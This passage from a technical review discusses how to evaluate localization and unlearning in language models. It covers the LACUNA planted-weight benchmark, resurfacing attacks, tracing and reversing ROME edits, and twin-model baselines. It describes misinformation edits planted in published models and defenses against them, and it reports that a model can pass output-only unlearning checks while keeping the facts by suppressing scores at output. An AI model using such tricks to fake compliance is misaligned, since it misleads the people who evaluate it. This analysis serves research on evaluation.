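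After this, the model had learned the data but often didn't answer questions in the required form. Boglioni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the last two layers on questions about 150 of the profiles, which they excluded from the unlearning tests. They kept the planted weights fixed during this stage.

Freezing weights usually saves computation because the program can skip their gradients. With LACUNA's masks, the set of trainable weights changes with every example, so the program has to compute all gradients and then discard most of them. A separate mask for each group would also take too much memory, so LACUNA stores one 32-bit number per weight, with one bit for each group, which allows up to 32 groups.

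The 5% share is a compromise. A smaller share would give a more precise target, but with 1% or 2% neither model memorized enough of the data. Capacity alone doesn't seem to explain this limit, since 5% of the 1B model (about 50 million weights) was enough, while 2% of the 7B model (roughly 140 million) was not.

Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole attention heads and whole neurons. The models memorized about as much with these as with scattered single weights. The researchers chose single weights because this requires no assumptions about a model's architecture. This choice has a large effect on the scores.

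### What the checks on the models cover

Boglioni and colleagues tested memorization by asking the model for each piece of data and counting the profiles it answered correctly. The 7B model memorized more than the 1B model, and both memorized less than they did when training could change all the weights. The released test uses only data that the model can reproduce. Enough profiles met this condition even for birth cities, the field the models memorized least. For each of four fields (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's license number), the test has 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain.

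General ability hardly changed. On the common multiple-choice tests HellaSwag, MMLU and both parts of ARC, the planted models scored slightly above or below the originals. The largest reported difference was four points, on the easier part of ARC for the 7B model, and the harder part showed the opposite trend.

Another check tested whether the masks leave an obvious trace in the weights. A classifier for detecting the effect of masked training reached an F1 score of 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). An unlearning method is therefore unlikely to find the planted weights from their size or distribution alone.

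The paper does not test, in its main text or appendices, whether the planted weights alone hold the data. Because of the masks, text about these people never directly changed any other weight, and in that sense the model could not have learned the data without the planted weights. But the other weights were learning from ordinary text at the same time, and they may have adapted to changes in the planted weights. Chen and colleagues found that the components a model uses for a task can shift during training, so some doubt about where the data ended up is reasonable.

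A reset test would reduce this doubt. It would restore the forget groups' weights to their values before planting, then do the same for an equally large random set of weights outside all six groups. Both resets would undo some ordinary learning, but if the planted weights hold the data, only the first should remove most of the answers.

The planted weights may also hold only part of the answer, because an email address often resembles its owner's name and a model may be able to guess some of it from general knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues describe email addresses as more predictable than driver's license numbers.

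### Localization precision as an AUC

Localization precision measures how well the changes made by an unlearning method separate the planted weights of the forget groups from all other weights. Every weight gets a score sᵢ based on how it changed. The score for the whole method is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals a simple probability:

AUC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ P(sᵢ = sⱼ)

Here i is a random planted weight and j is a random unplanted weight. Suppose two planted weights have scores of 5 and 2, and three unplanted weights have scores of 4, 1 and 0. The planted weight has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they rank planted weights higher no more often than chance.

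The per-weight score can take several forms. Let θ_pre be a weight's value before planting, θ_inj its value after planting, and θ_unl its value after unlearning. Planting changed the weight by Δ_inj = θ_inj − θ_pre, and unlearning changed it by Δ_unl = θ_unl − θ_inj.

| Family | Typical score | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|Δ_unl\| | unlearning changed the weight a lot |
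| Reversal | (\|Δ_inj\| − \|θ_unl − θ_pre\|) / \|Δ_inj\| | unlearning moved the weight back toward its value before planting |
| Contrast | \|Δ_unl\| − \|Δ_control\| | the weight changed more than it did when the same method ran on a model without planted data |
| Composite | logistic regression on all of these | the combined signs point to a planted weight |

Each family except the composite has several variants, such as one that ranks the change within its weight matrix. Boglioni and colleagues compute the AUC for every applicable score and report the highest, so each unlearning method gets the score most favorable to it. The contrast scores are undefined only for OracleGrad.

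### Four unlearning methods

AlphaEdit computes its edits much as MEMIT does, then restricts them to directions that should leave the outputs for other known facts unchanged. Boglioni and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward output matrices of layers 4 to 8. MemFlex compares the gradients of the forget and retain data and updates only the modules where the gradients differ most.

SimNPO doesn't localize anything. It fine-tunes the model with the loss

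ℓ = −(2/β) ln σ( −(β/|y|) ln π(y|x) − δ )

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer to be forgotten, |y| is its length in tokens, σ is the sigmoid function, and β and δ are settings. The loss falls as the answer becomes less probable. The push is strong while the model still remembers the answer and fades once it has forgotten, which limits needless damage. A second term trains the model on the retain set.

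OracleGrad is a reference rather than a usable method, because it requires knowing which weights belong to the forget groups. It changes only those weights, using a simple objective called Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

These are the results for email addresses on the 1B model. The first two rows of percentages show the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model still predicts.

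| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization precision (AUC) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| Forget set, correct tokens | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Retain set, correct tokens | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Retain set, probability of the answer | 4.5% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Change on ARC, easier part | 0.0 | −6.0 | −18.0 | +2.0 |
| Change on MMLU | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |

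OracleGrad removes the most target data and does little other damage. AlphaEdit damages the answers it should keep even more than those it should remove. MemFlex scores 98.0% on the retain set when we count tokens, but the probability of those answers has dropped to 1.7%, so it preserves them much less well than that score suggests. SimNPO mainly harms general ability. Its loss of 18 points on the easier ARC questions may overstate this harm, since every change on ARC and HellaSwag is a multiple of two points, as it would be if each test had only 50 questions. The harm is clearer on the 7B model, where SimNPO lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU, depending on the field, and OracleGrad lost at most 1.5.

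The paper's conclusion that OracleGrad had the best forgetting and retention doesn't hold for every field. For phone numbers on the 1B model, MemFlex left 1.5% of the tokens, SimNPO 1.7% and OracleGrad 6.3%. The order was different on the 7B model, but OracleGrad again forgot the least of the three. Each method's localization precision hardly varies across the two models and four fields. AlphaEdit and MemFlex score 0.500 or 0.501, SimNPO 0.512 to 0.516, and OracleGrad 0.910 to 0.915.

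### How much data resurfaced

To test whether the data was still in the model, Boglioni and colleagues used a resurfacing attack. They fine-tuned the last two layers again on memorized profiles that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked the model for each forgotten item 200 times and counted the profiles for which it gave the right answer at least once.

For email addresses, the attack recovered large parts of the forget set after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and the least after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that localization precision is linked to real erasure. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. On the 7B model, MemFlex had a localization precision of 0.500 and leaked no phone numbers.

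OracleGrad has an advantage on every field except the two that are hardest to guess. An email address that appears once in 200 attempts may be partly a guess from the person's name. Running the same attack on a model that was not trained on the profiles would show how often that happens.

The attack is also fairly weak. If it follows the original procedure, it changes only the last two layers, so it can recover only data that the earlier layers still pass on. Training all weights might recover more data. Boglioni and colleagues call the attack straightforward and don't draw conclusions from the 7B model's generally lower leakage, since the difference may come from the attack rather than the model.

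### Why most methods score 0.5

Boglioni and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that current methods fail to target the weights that store the data. But we should expect almost any method to score near 0.5, even one that chose layers well, because the planted weights are a uniformly random sample.

If the unlearning method's scores don't depend on which weights the builders drew, its expected AUC is exactly 0.5. For any two eligible weights i and j, the draw is as likely to include i and leave out j as to do the reverse. If i has the higher score, the pair counts as a success in the first case and a failure in the second, so it contributes ½ on average. A tie contributes ½ either way. With millions of weights, the actual AUC will be very close to 0.5.

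Now suppose that layers 4 to 8 really do most of the work of recalling personal data, and that an editor changes all the weights in these layers and no others. Let q be the share of eligible weights in those layers. The builders drew the same percentage from everywhere, so the editor changes a share q of the planted weights and the same share q of the others. If every changed weight has a score of 1 and every unchanged weight a score of 0, then

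AUC = q(1 − q) + ½[q² + (1 − q)²] = ½

The first term covers pairs in which only the planted weight changed, and the second covers ties. The result is 0.5 for any q, so it is also 0.5 for any choice of layers, modules or neurons that ignores the mask. LACUNA does not define any layer as the correct one.

Boglioni and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. For methods that can edit only certain components, such as AlphaEdit and MemFlex, they also measured precision within those components, and it did not improve. This rules out the possibility that these methods select the right weights within the right matrix and score badly only because they do not edit the others.

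It doesn't show that they could have done better, because the same problem exists inside a matrix. A rank-one update changes the entry in row r and column c by aᵣb_c, the product of one number for the row and one for the column. The planted entries are scattered without regard to rows or columns. An update that sums a modest number of these products, about one per edited fact, cannot match a pattern of millions of independent random choices.

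Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar limitation. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the gradient for one of its entries on a single token is

∂L/∂W_rc = δᵣx_c

where δᵣ measures how the loss reacts to output r. The formula doesn't contain the entry's own history. A planted weight and its unplanted neighbor get gradients of the same form, even if only one of them learned the email address. To tell them apart reliably, a method would probably need the weights from before planting, which someone who wants to unlearn data from an ordinary model may not have.

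The near-chance scores are accurate, but they can't distinguish poor localization from a target too fine for any method of that kind to find. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole heads and neurons, then set them aside. Those masks would give a more informative test, because a method that selects neurons could succeed or fail on them, while it is almost certain to fail on the released version of LACUNA. Success is plausible because INJ shows that methods can find planted neurons well above chance.

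### What the scores of 0.515 and 0.915 mean

With so many weights, SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 is too far from 0.5 to be chance, but it doesn't show that SimNPO specifically targets the data to be forgotten. When Boglioni and colleagues counted all six groups as planted, including the retain groups, SimNPO scored 0.519 for email addresses on the 1B model.

If SimNPO had a special effect only on the forget groups' weights, adding the retain groups should have diluted the signal to about 0.508. If it affected the weights of all six groups equally, the 0.519 would imply about 0.516 for the forget groups alone, because some of the "other" weights in that comparison are also planted. This is close to the reported 0.515. The results for the remaining fields and the 7B model fit the second explanation about as well. The small excess seems to mark planted weights in general, whether or not the model should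 forget the data planted in them.

Some of the excess may come from how LACUNA computes the scores. The argument about random masks assumes that the scores don't depend on the mask, but the reversal scores contain Δ_inj, and planting may have changed the planted weights more than the others. Suppose planting moved a planted weight by 2 and another weight by 1, and an unlearning method then moves each by 3 in a random direction. The planted weight's reversal score is −1.5 or 0.5, and the other weight's is −3 or −1. The planted weight scores higher in three of the four combinations, which gives an AUC of 0.75 even though the method treated both weights alike. The paper doesn't state which score gave SimNPO its best result, so the size of this effect is unknown.

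OracleGrad's AUC of 0.915 follows from its design, and Boglioni and colleagues call it trivial. OracleGrad never changes an unplanted weight, so ranking weights by how much they changed would give an AUC of 1.0 if every planted weight had changed measurably. Planted weights that didn't change tie with the unplanted ones, so if a share f of the planted weights changed, the AUC is 0.5 + f/2. An AUC of at most 0.915 therefore means that at most 83% of the planted weights changed.

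LACUNA also scores unlearning methods on the weights they change, which can differ from the weights a localization method identifies. AlphaEdit's result is particularly weak evidence about causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing and instead took the early-to-middle layers from earlier work on AlphaEdit. Even if they had run it, causal tracing identifies layers and tokens, so it could not have picked out single weights.

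### Whether OracleGrad contradicts Lee and colleagues

Boglioni and colleagues argue that unlearning becomes much easier once localization succeeds. But Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in chosen neurons and found that unlearning there was no better than unlearning in a random region. Boglioni and colleagues cite this paper only as evidence that unlearning doesn't depend on the parameters that localization methods select. Its central result is stronger, because Lee and colleagues tested the true location of the knowledge, not one selected by a localization method.

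The two setups differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget data is | weight vectors of 10% of feed-forward neurons | 15% of eligible weights, in attention and feed-forward layers |
| Other weights during planting | frozen | learn from ordinary text |
| Compared with the planted region | a random region of equal size, with the same objective | other unlearning methods, with other objectives |
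| Outcome measured | trade-off between forgetting and retention | forgetting, retention, general ability and resurfacing |

LACUNA's results don't conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who varied only the location. LACUNA shows that OracleGrad, a method with access to the true location, does well on most measures. It can't show that the location is the reason, because OracleGrad also differs from its competitors in objective, training length and the number of weights it may change. On the 1B model, for instance, OracleGrad trained for 200 epochs and MemFlex for 20.

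Localization precision doesn't explain the differences in resurfacing either. For email addresses, SimNPO leaked much less than AlphaEdit, although their precision differs by only 0.015. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted resurfacing equally well, although their precision differs by 0.4. If precision were the main cause of lasting erasure, the larger difference in precision should have come with the larger difference in resurfacing.

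LACUNA doesn't include a control that runs OracleGrad on a random 15% of the weights with the same objective and settings, though it has the models and masks to do so. If the attack recovered more data after unlearning at the random weights than at the planted ones, the difference would come from the location. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the two versions would look alike before the attack. They could still differ afterwards, since only unlearning at the planted weights changes what those weights learned.

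### Responses in September 2026

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Strategy* that a method can find where data is stored without showing where to unlearn it. In their main experiment, they planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, some in the model's own weights and some in a LoRA module, a small set of added weights. A localization score distinguished the two groups of facts with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned each of 36 facts in both places, with about the same number of trainable weights. Unlearning worked better where the fact was stored for only 17 of the 36.

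The place where a fact was stored matched the place where unlearning worked better about half the time, almost entirely because unlearning in the LoRA module worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. The reported figures fit an even split, with 18 facts in each place. With that split, the two places can match for only 17 or 19 facts. The experiment shows that one place can be better for almost every fact, much as Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered more for ROME than the tracing results for individual facts. It doesn't show whether knowing a fact's location would help in choosing among places that otherwise work equally well.

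Qian and colleagues also used the 7B LACUNA model to compare ten ways of choosing which neurons' weight vectors to update. Every selection had the same number of weights. Their score J is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else, so it measures results and not localization precision. The table gives the average over 12 runs for a random draw and five of the selection methods, under two unlearning objectives. (NPO is the objective from which SimNPO derives.)

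| Neurons selected by | J with NPO | J with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Activations | 6.17 | 1.59 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 |
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 |

The random draw came second to last with NPO and last with SimNPO. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, it did better than activations, MemFlex and WAGLE. When they selected 5% of the neurons instead of 10%, however, WAGLE had a marginally better trade-off than the random draw (0.526 against 0.521) but a worse MU95. Qian and colleagues report their averages without error margins, but the gaps suggest that the choice of neurons can matter.

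Every weight vector in LACUNA contains roughly the same share of the planted weights, so no choice of neurons is much closer to the data than any other. The better selections must therefore have an advantage other than finding the planted weights, such as including neurons that respond strongly to the questions. This supports the paper's title better than the LoRA experiment does. The best selection also depends on the objective, since Projected Causal ranks first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while FILA moves from eighth to second.

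With Gradient Difference, the objective that OracleGrad uses, the results depend heavily on the type of data. Qian and colleagues' own selection method predicts how an update will affect each group of weights and revisits the selection during training. This method trailed Projected Causal by an average of 7.1 points over the four fields, and almost all of the gap came from birth cities. A result for email addresses alone, like the one in LACUNA's main text, may therefore not generalize well to other data. Qian and colleagues leave tests under stronger attacks to future work, so their comparison doesn't show whether unlearning at the planted weights lasts longer.

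*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* lists LACUNA among the controlled tests of localization, but it tests whether unlearning is easier when a model keeps the data to forget separate from the rest. It trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed articles about biology into a small part of each network for a varying share of the training. It then removed the biology with three standard unlearning methods that used no information about the routing. At the same level of forgetting, under two of the methods, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much performance on other text as the model without routing. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the error margins overlapped.

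LACUNA's masks also separate the data to forget from the data to keep by having them train different weights. This separation, which an ordinarily trained model would lack, may partly explain OracleGrad's good retention. This inference is tentative because the Wikipedia study measured separation in the models' internal states, and two sets of data can train different weights but still produce similar states.

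## Recovering a known edit from the edited model

Boglioni and colleagues needed billions of training tokens to plant their data. A recorded edit gives a ground-truth location with far less computation. ROME changes one matrix in a single step, so a researcher who keeps a copy of the original model knows which weights changed, by how much, and what the model answered before. The researcher can then test whether a method can find, read or undo the edit without the copy.

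In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat recovering an edit as a defense against people who edit misinformation into a model and then publish it. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with ROME, one fact at a time, and kept 100 successful edits for each of 31 CounterFact relations. In their scenario, the defender has the edited model but not the original weight matrix, and doesn't know the subject, the relation or the new answer.

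### Finding the edited layer

A rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of a matrix. This raises the average similarity between rows only if it moves most of them in the same direction. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the edit adds (1, 1) to both, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their similarity rises to 0.8. If it adds (1, 1) to the first and subtracts it from the second, they become (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and their similarity falls to −0.89.

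In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction. At exactly 80%, two random rows move together in 68% of cases and apart in 32%, so the gains in similarity outweigh the losses. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity in the edited matrix rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation, well above the values for unedited layers. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved each way, and the average stayed near zero. A rank-one edit therefore does not always raise the average similarity between rows.

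This test checks for an unusual matrix, regardless of which fact the edit concerns. It would not help with a fact learned in ordinary training, and probably not with LACUNA's planted weights.

### Reading what the edit wrote

To infer the relation, Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier on 50 edits per relation. Choosing among 30 relations, the classifier identified the correct one for 65% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, 57% in GPT-J and 27% in Llama 3, compared with less than 4% for guessing.

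Their method for reading the new answer, EditScope, uses the matrix in place of a prompt:

1. They put an edited matrix into the model and feed it five new tokens with random embeddings, which are the same every time.
2. They train the other weights in the edited layer so that the model outputs the new answer for that edit.
3. They do this with 600 edited matrices from 20 relations, then test the result on matrices that they held back.

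EditScope identified the correct answer for 91% to 99% of the held-out edits, and for 87% to nearly 100% of edits from 11 relations not used in its training. Youssef and colleagues think it works mainly because ROME makes the new answer so probable that it appears even without the subject's name. Training later layers instead worked less well the further they were from the edited layer.

EditScope always outputs an answer because its training data contains only edited matrices, so it can't show that a model is unedited. The training data also doesn't match the scenario well, because all 600 matrices are edited copies of the original, which the defender supposedly doesn't have. A defender who did have it could find the edit by subtracting the original matrix from the edited one. Without it, the defender would have to make the training edits on top of the unknown edit, and the experiments don't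 test that case.

### Undoing the edit without the original weights

The reversal method needs no training examples. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one terms and orders them by size:

V′ = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + s₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ …

The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ have length 1, and sᵢ is the size of the i-th term. If the edit is large compared with everything else in the matrix, it will dominate the first term or the first few, so removing those terms removes the edit.

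For example, suppose V is a diagonal matrix with the entries 3, 2 and 1, which are also the sizes of its terms. An edit that adds 10 to the second entry creates a term of size 12. Removing that term leaves 3, 0 and 1, which eliminates the edit but also the original entry of 2. An edit that adds 0.5 to the third entry creates a term of only 1.5, so removing the largest term, which is still 3, would damage the model and leave the edit in place.

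In GPT-2 XL, the first term was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several terms. Youssef and colleagues tested the reversal on 310 edits and counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Step (ROME edits) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
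|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer read, familiar relations | 99.4% | 97.6% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| New answer read, unseen relations | 99.7% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Original token restored, 1 term removed | 87.1% | 32.3% | 5.5% | 31.9% |
| Original token restored, 15 terms removed | 93.9% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| Edited answer remains, 15 terms removed | 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 24.5% |

The other next-token probabilities recovered too. With 15 terms removed, the average KL divergence from the original model fell from 6.04 to 0.009 in GPT-2 XL, and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5.

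Some failed repairs still produce an answer close to the original. Youssef and colleagues give the example of David Beckham, whom the original GPT-2 XL called a "soccer player" and the repaired model called a "footballer". The two terms are similar in meaning, as they note, but the edit's target was "football", so "footballer" may also be a remnant of the edit.

Removing terms can also help show whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed from 0 to 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same Wikipedia text. GPT-J wrote 2.46 on average with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36, but the row test had shown no difference there.

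### Editors that spread their changes

Youssef and colleagues repeated the tests with three editors that change several matrices at once. MEND uses a separately trained network to compute the changes and alters six matrices. MEMIT and AlphaEdit alter five. The reversal removes the same number of terms from every edited matrix, and the table gives the number that worked best.

| Editor | Model | New answer read | Original token restored | Terms removed |
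|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 74.4% | 1 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% | 1 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

The answer can be read from the edited model only if the edit stands out in the weights, though the edit doesn't have to be a single rank-one change. AlphaEdit's changes stand out much less because their direction is restricted. The quick reversal also requires an edit that stands out, and with MEMIT it was harder when the model contained 1,000 edits instead of one.

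The reversal in AlphaEdit's last row is hard to describe as finding an edit. Llama 3's matrices have at most 4,096 terms each, so the reversal discarded more than half of the terms in five layers, and the model still returned to its original next token in 64% of cases. Those answers can't have depended much on the discarded terms. They may not have depended on the edited matrices at all, since other layers can supply the original fact. Setting the edited matrices to zero would test this. If the original answer came back just as often, the reversal would not be evidence that the remaining terms hold the fact.

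A successful reversal shows that the edit had not erased the original fact from the model. Removing most of ROME's update usually brings back the old answer. This kind of override could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked in so many layers.

### Internal features that change after an edit

*Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) uses an edit to locate the original fact. It edits Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, compares the model's internal features before and after, and treats the features that changed as related to the fact.

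They get the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognizable theme, such as Paris museums. An attribution graph then estimates how the active features influence each other and the answer. Each node in the graph is one feature at one token. The method has five steps:

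1. Edit the fact, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.
2. Build the graph for the same prompt before and after the edit, with the same transcoder.
3. Compute how far each node's activation a moved: δ = (a_after − a_before) / max(a_after, a_before). A node that vanished scores −1, and one that appeared scores 1.
4. Discard nodes that moved less than a threshold, set by how much nodes move on prompts about other subjects.
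5. Rank the rest by |δ| · |ΔI|, where I is the node's share of the influence on the answer ("Paris" before the edit and "Rome" after it).

Step 4 is essential. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the post-edit graph had not been active before the edit, and 27.2% of the nodes in the pre-edit graph disappeared. The threshold reduced the nodes counted as changed to 14.0% of the post-edit graph and 3.2% of the pre-edit graph.

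The researchers tested the selected nodes on 24 edits by setting them to chosen values in the *unedited* model. Scores are logits relative to the average over the vocabulary. Setting the top 5% of the new nodes raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of nodes chosen only by their influence in the edited model's graph. The vanished nodes lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, and the nodes chosen by influence lowered it by 41.3. With the threshold from step 4, the nodes chosen by influence lowered it more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8 for the vanished nodes.

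The ranking formula helps explain the weak result for the old answer. A vanished node has |δ| = 1 and no influence after the edit, so its rank depends only on its influence before the edit. The method therefore ranks nodes by influence, as the comparison method does, but leaves out those that survived the edit. For "Paris", leaving them out gained almost nothing, so comparing the two graphs added little to what the original graph already showed.

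The patches are also stronger than a deletion, because a large negative value can push the model away from the answer, as an edit can. The researchers tried values down to −8 times a node's normal activation and used the most effective one for each set.

### The original fact or the disturbance

The Eiffel Tower example suggests that most of what *Circuit-Diff* finds is the edit and its effects. New nodes formed a band in layers 7 to 10 at the subject's last token, inside the range where MEMIT writes. The vanished nodes were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. The nodes' themes convincingly match a change from Paris to Rome. One vanished node responds to the Louvre and another to the French Revolution, while some new nodes respond to Roman legions and to Romulus and Remus. But any edit that changes the answer from Paris to Rome could change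 late features this way, wherever the model had stored the original fact.

A feature that supplied "Paris" could even go unnoticed. If the edit only overrides it, the feature stays active and neither vanishes nor appears.

The method can't detect the changed weights directly either. The transcoder's features respond to the vector that enters a layer, and MEMIT changes only what the layer adds to that vector. The features in the first edited layer are therefore the same before and after the edit. The change goes into the error term, which covers whatever the transcoder can't reproduce, and features respond to it only in later layers. One score measures how much of the answer the graph traces through features rather than error terms. It fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts and hardly changed on unrelated ones.

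Some features changed in many unrelated edits. One in layer 7 was among the top features in 12 of 25 edits, with no clear theme. The researchers think it tracks the act of writing a fact rather than the fact itself, and their software flags such features. They also warn that a wrong localization can look convincing.

A direct test would edit the same fact twice, once in layers 3 to 10 and once in a later range. If the selected features moved with the edit, the method would be finding the edit. If the same features vanished both times, they would at least be specific to the old answer, but they could prepare that answer rather than store it.

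### Successful and failed edits compared

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked for the components that put an edit into effect. They compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods (ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing) in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. In-context editing only adds text to the prompt. For each attention or feed-forward output c, they computed its contribution to an answer y:

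C(y) = ln p(y | h + c) − ln p(y | h)

Here h is the running vector at the prompt's last token just before the model adds c. If adding c raises the probability of "English" from 0.10 to 0.30, the contribution is ln 3, or 1.10. They then subtracted the same component's contribution in the unedited model.

The methods showed a similar pattern in both models. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one. In GPT-2 XL, feed-forward layers did very little to promote the new answer.

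We can check the result against the known location of these edits. ROME changed only a feed-forward matrix in layer 17 of GPT-2 XL and left every attention weight the same, so "middle-to-late attention" would be wrong as a claim about where the new fact is stored. It is plausible as a claim about the fact's route, because ROME acts at the subject's last token and attention has to carry its effect to the end of the prompt. Such a pattern can't identify the edited layer, because the patterns were similar for fine-tuning, which changed layer 0 of the same model, and for in-context editing, which changed no weights.

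The comparison with failed edits is of limited help. The contributions of all components add up to the total rise in the answer's log-probability between the first layer and the last, so successful edits must have a larger sum for the new answer. Only the distribution of that sum over the components is informative. ROME's failures may also be unusual cases, since its accuracy was 1.00 on the 120 CounterFact edits that Cao and colleagues used to compare editing methods.

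Cao and colleagues checked the pattern by steering, which shifts a model's activations toward those it has when it gives the new answer. Steering the attention outputs of GPT-2 XL worked for 98% of edits in layers 15 to 40 and for 18% in layers 0 to 25. Steering the feed-forward outputs never worked for more than about 4%, although ROME changes a feed-forward layer and almost always succeeds. The best place to intervene evidently depends on the kind of intervention. The result also doesn't narrow down the layers much, because steering the running vector just after attention worked as well in layers 31 to 47 as in layers 15 to 40.

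### A twin that never saw the facts

An unlearned model can also be evaluated without reference to location, by comparing it with a twin that never saw the data to be forgotten. Yang and Yeung (July 2026) built such twins in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They trained a base model on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, and trained its twin the same way but without the four to forget. Nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, gave 45 pairs. They then produced 820 unlearned models to compare with the twins.

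Even the twin isn't an exact standard. When Yang and Yeung trained it again, the loss on the same fact changed, in nine out of ten cases, by at most 0.93 nats for a typical model family and at most 2.92 for Qwen. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) Differences within these ranges between an unlearned model and its twin could just be training noise.

Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model's output matches the twin's on the prompts used in training. Yang and Yeung found that this criterion favors models that still hold the facts. On new wordings of the prompts, the models that met it had a loss 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, so the answers they were meant to forget were about 17 times as probable as they should have been.

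Because the twin is what unlearning should produce, it can also be used to check whether a standard for unlearning is achievable. One proposed standard required a loss of at most 0.5 on the facts to keep, and required that a model that relearned the forgotten facts end up close to the model from before unlearning. The twin passed the whole standard in only 1 of 45 cases, and even the model from before unlearning met the first requirement in only 4, so the thresholds were too strict for any unlearning method to meet reliably.

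A better test compares a model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on 16 facts that nobody had taught it, each measured relative to the base model. It rejected the model from before unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the twin in 44. But Yang and Yeung could also fool this test by taking a model that still knew the facts and lowering the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount just before output. In 12 of 45 cases, this model passed every test that used only its outputs, including a comparison with the twin. Training it on the facts again would have revealed that it still knew them.

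These numbers come from small models with only four forgotten facts each, and Yang and Yeung estimated the training noise from three repeated runs per family.

### What a location shows and what a twin shows

If a method only lowered the output scores, checking the planted location would reveal this, because the weights there would be unchanged and still store all the planted knowledge. The twin's outputs can't reveal this, because two models can give the same answers while storing different knowledge.

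The twin, on the other hand, shows how the model should behave after unlearning. Suppose an unlearning method replaced LACUNA's planted weights with random numbers. Its localization precision could be close to 1, because it changed exactly the right weights. But it would also damage what those weights had learned from ordinary text, and comparing the model with a twin would show this.

A twin also shows how much of an answer a model can work out without having seen it. On TOFU, the twin's loss was about 0.5 to 2 on the data to forget and around 8 on unrelated new questions. A method that pushed the loss on the data to forget up to 8 would be removing more than the model had learned from that data. Knowing an edit's location doesn't show how much a model can guess, so it doesn't help with the guessable email addresses in LACUNA.

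Lee and colleagues' experiment had both references, since their model trained only on the retain set was a twin and they had chosen the planted vectors themselves. A recorded edit also supplies both. The original model is the twin, with no retraining noise, and the changed matrix is the location. But this is the location of the new, false fact. The researcher knows which weights the edit changed to produce "Rome", but not which weights stored "Paris", which the model learned in ordinary training. The original model shows only that "Paris" was the answer.

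## Models whose internal circuit is known by construction

In some testbeds, researchers choose an algorithm and then make a network that implements it. They therefore know how the whole model computes its answers, whereas with a recorded edit they know only where one new fact is. A localization method has to find the model's circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out a task, and researchers can check each part it identifies against the algorithm.

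### From three lines of code to four layers

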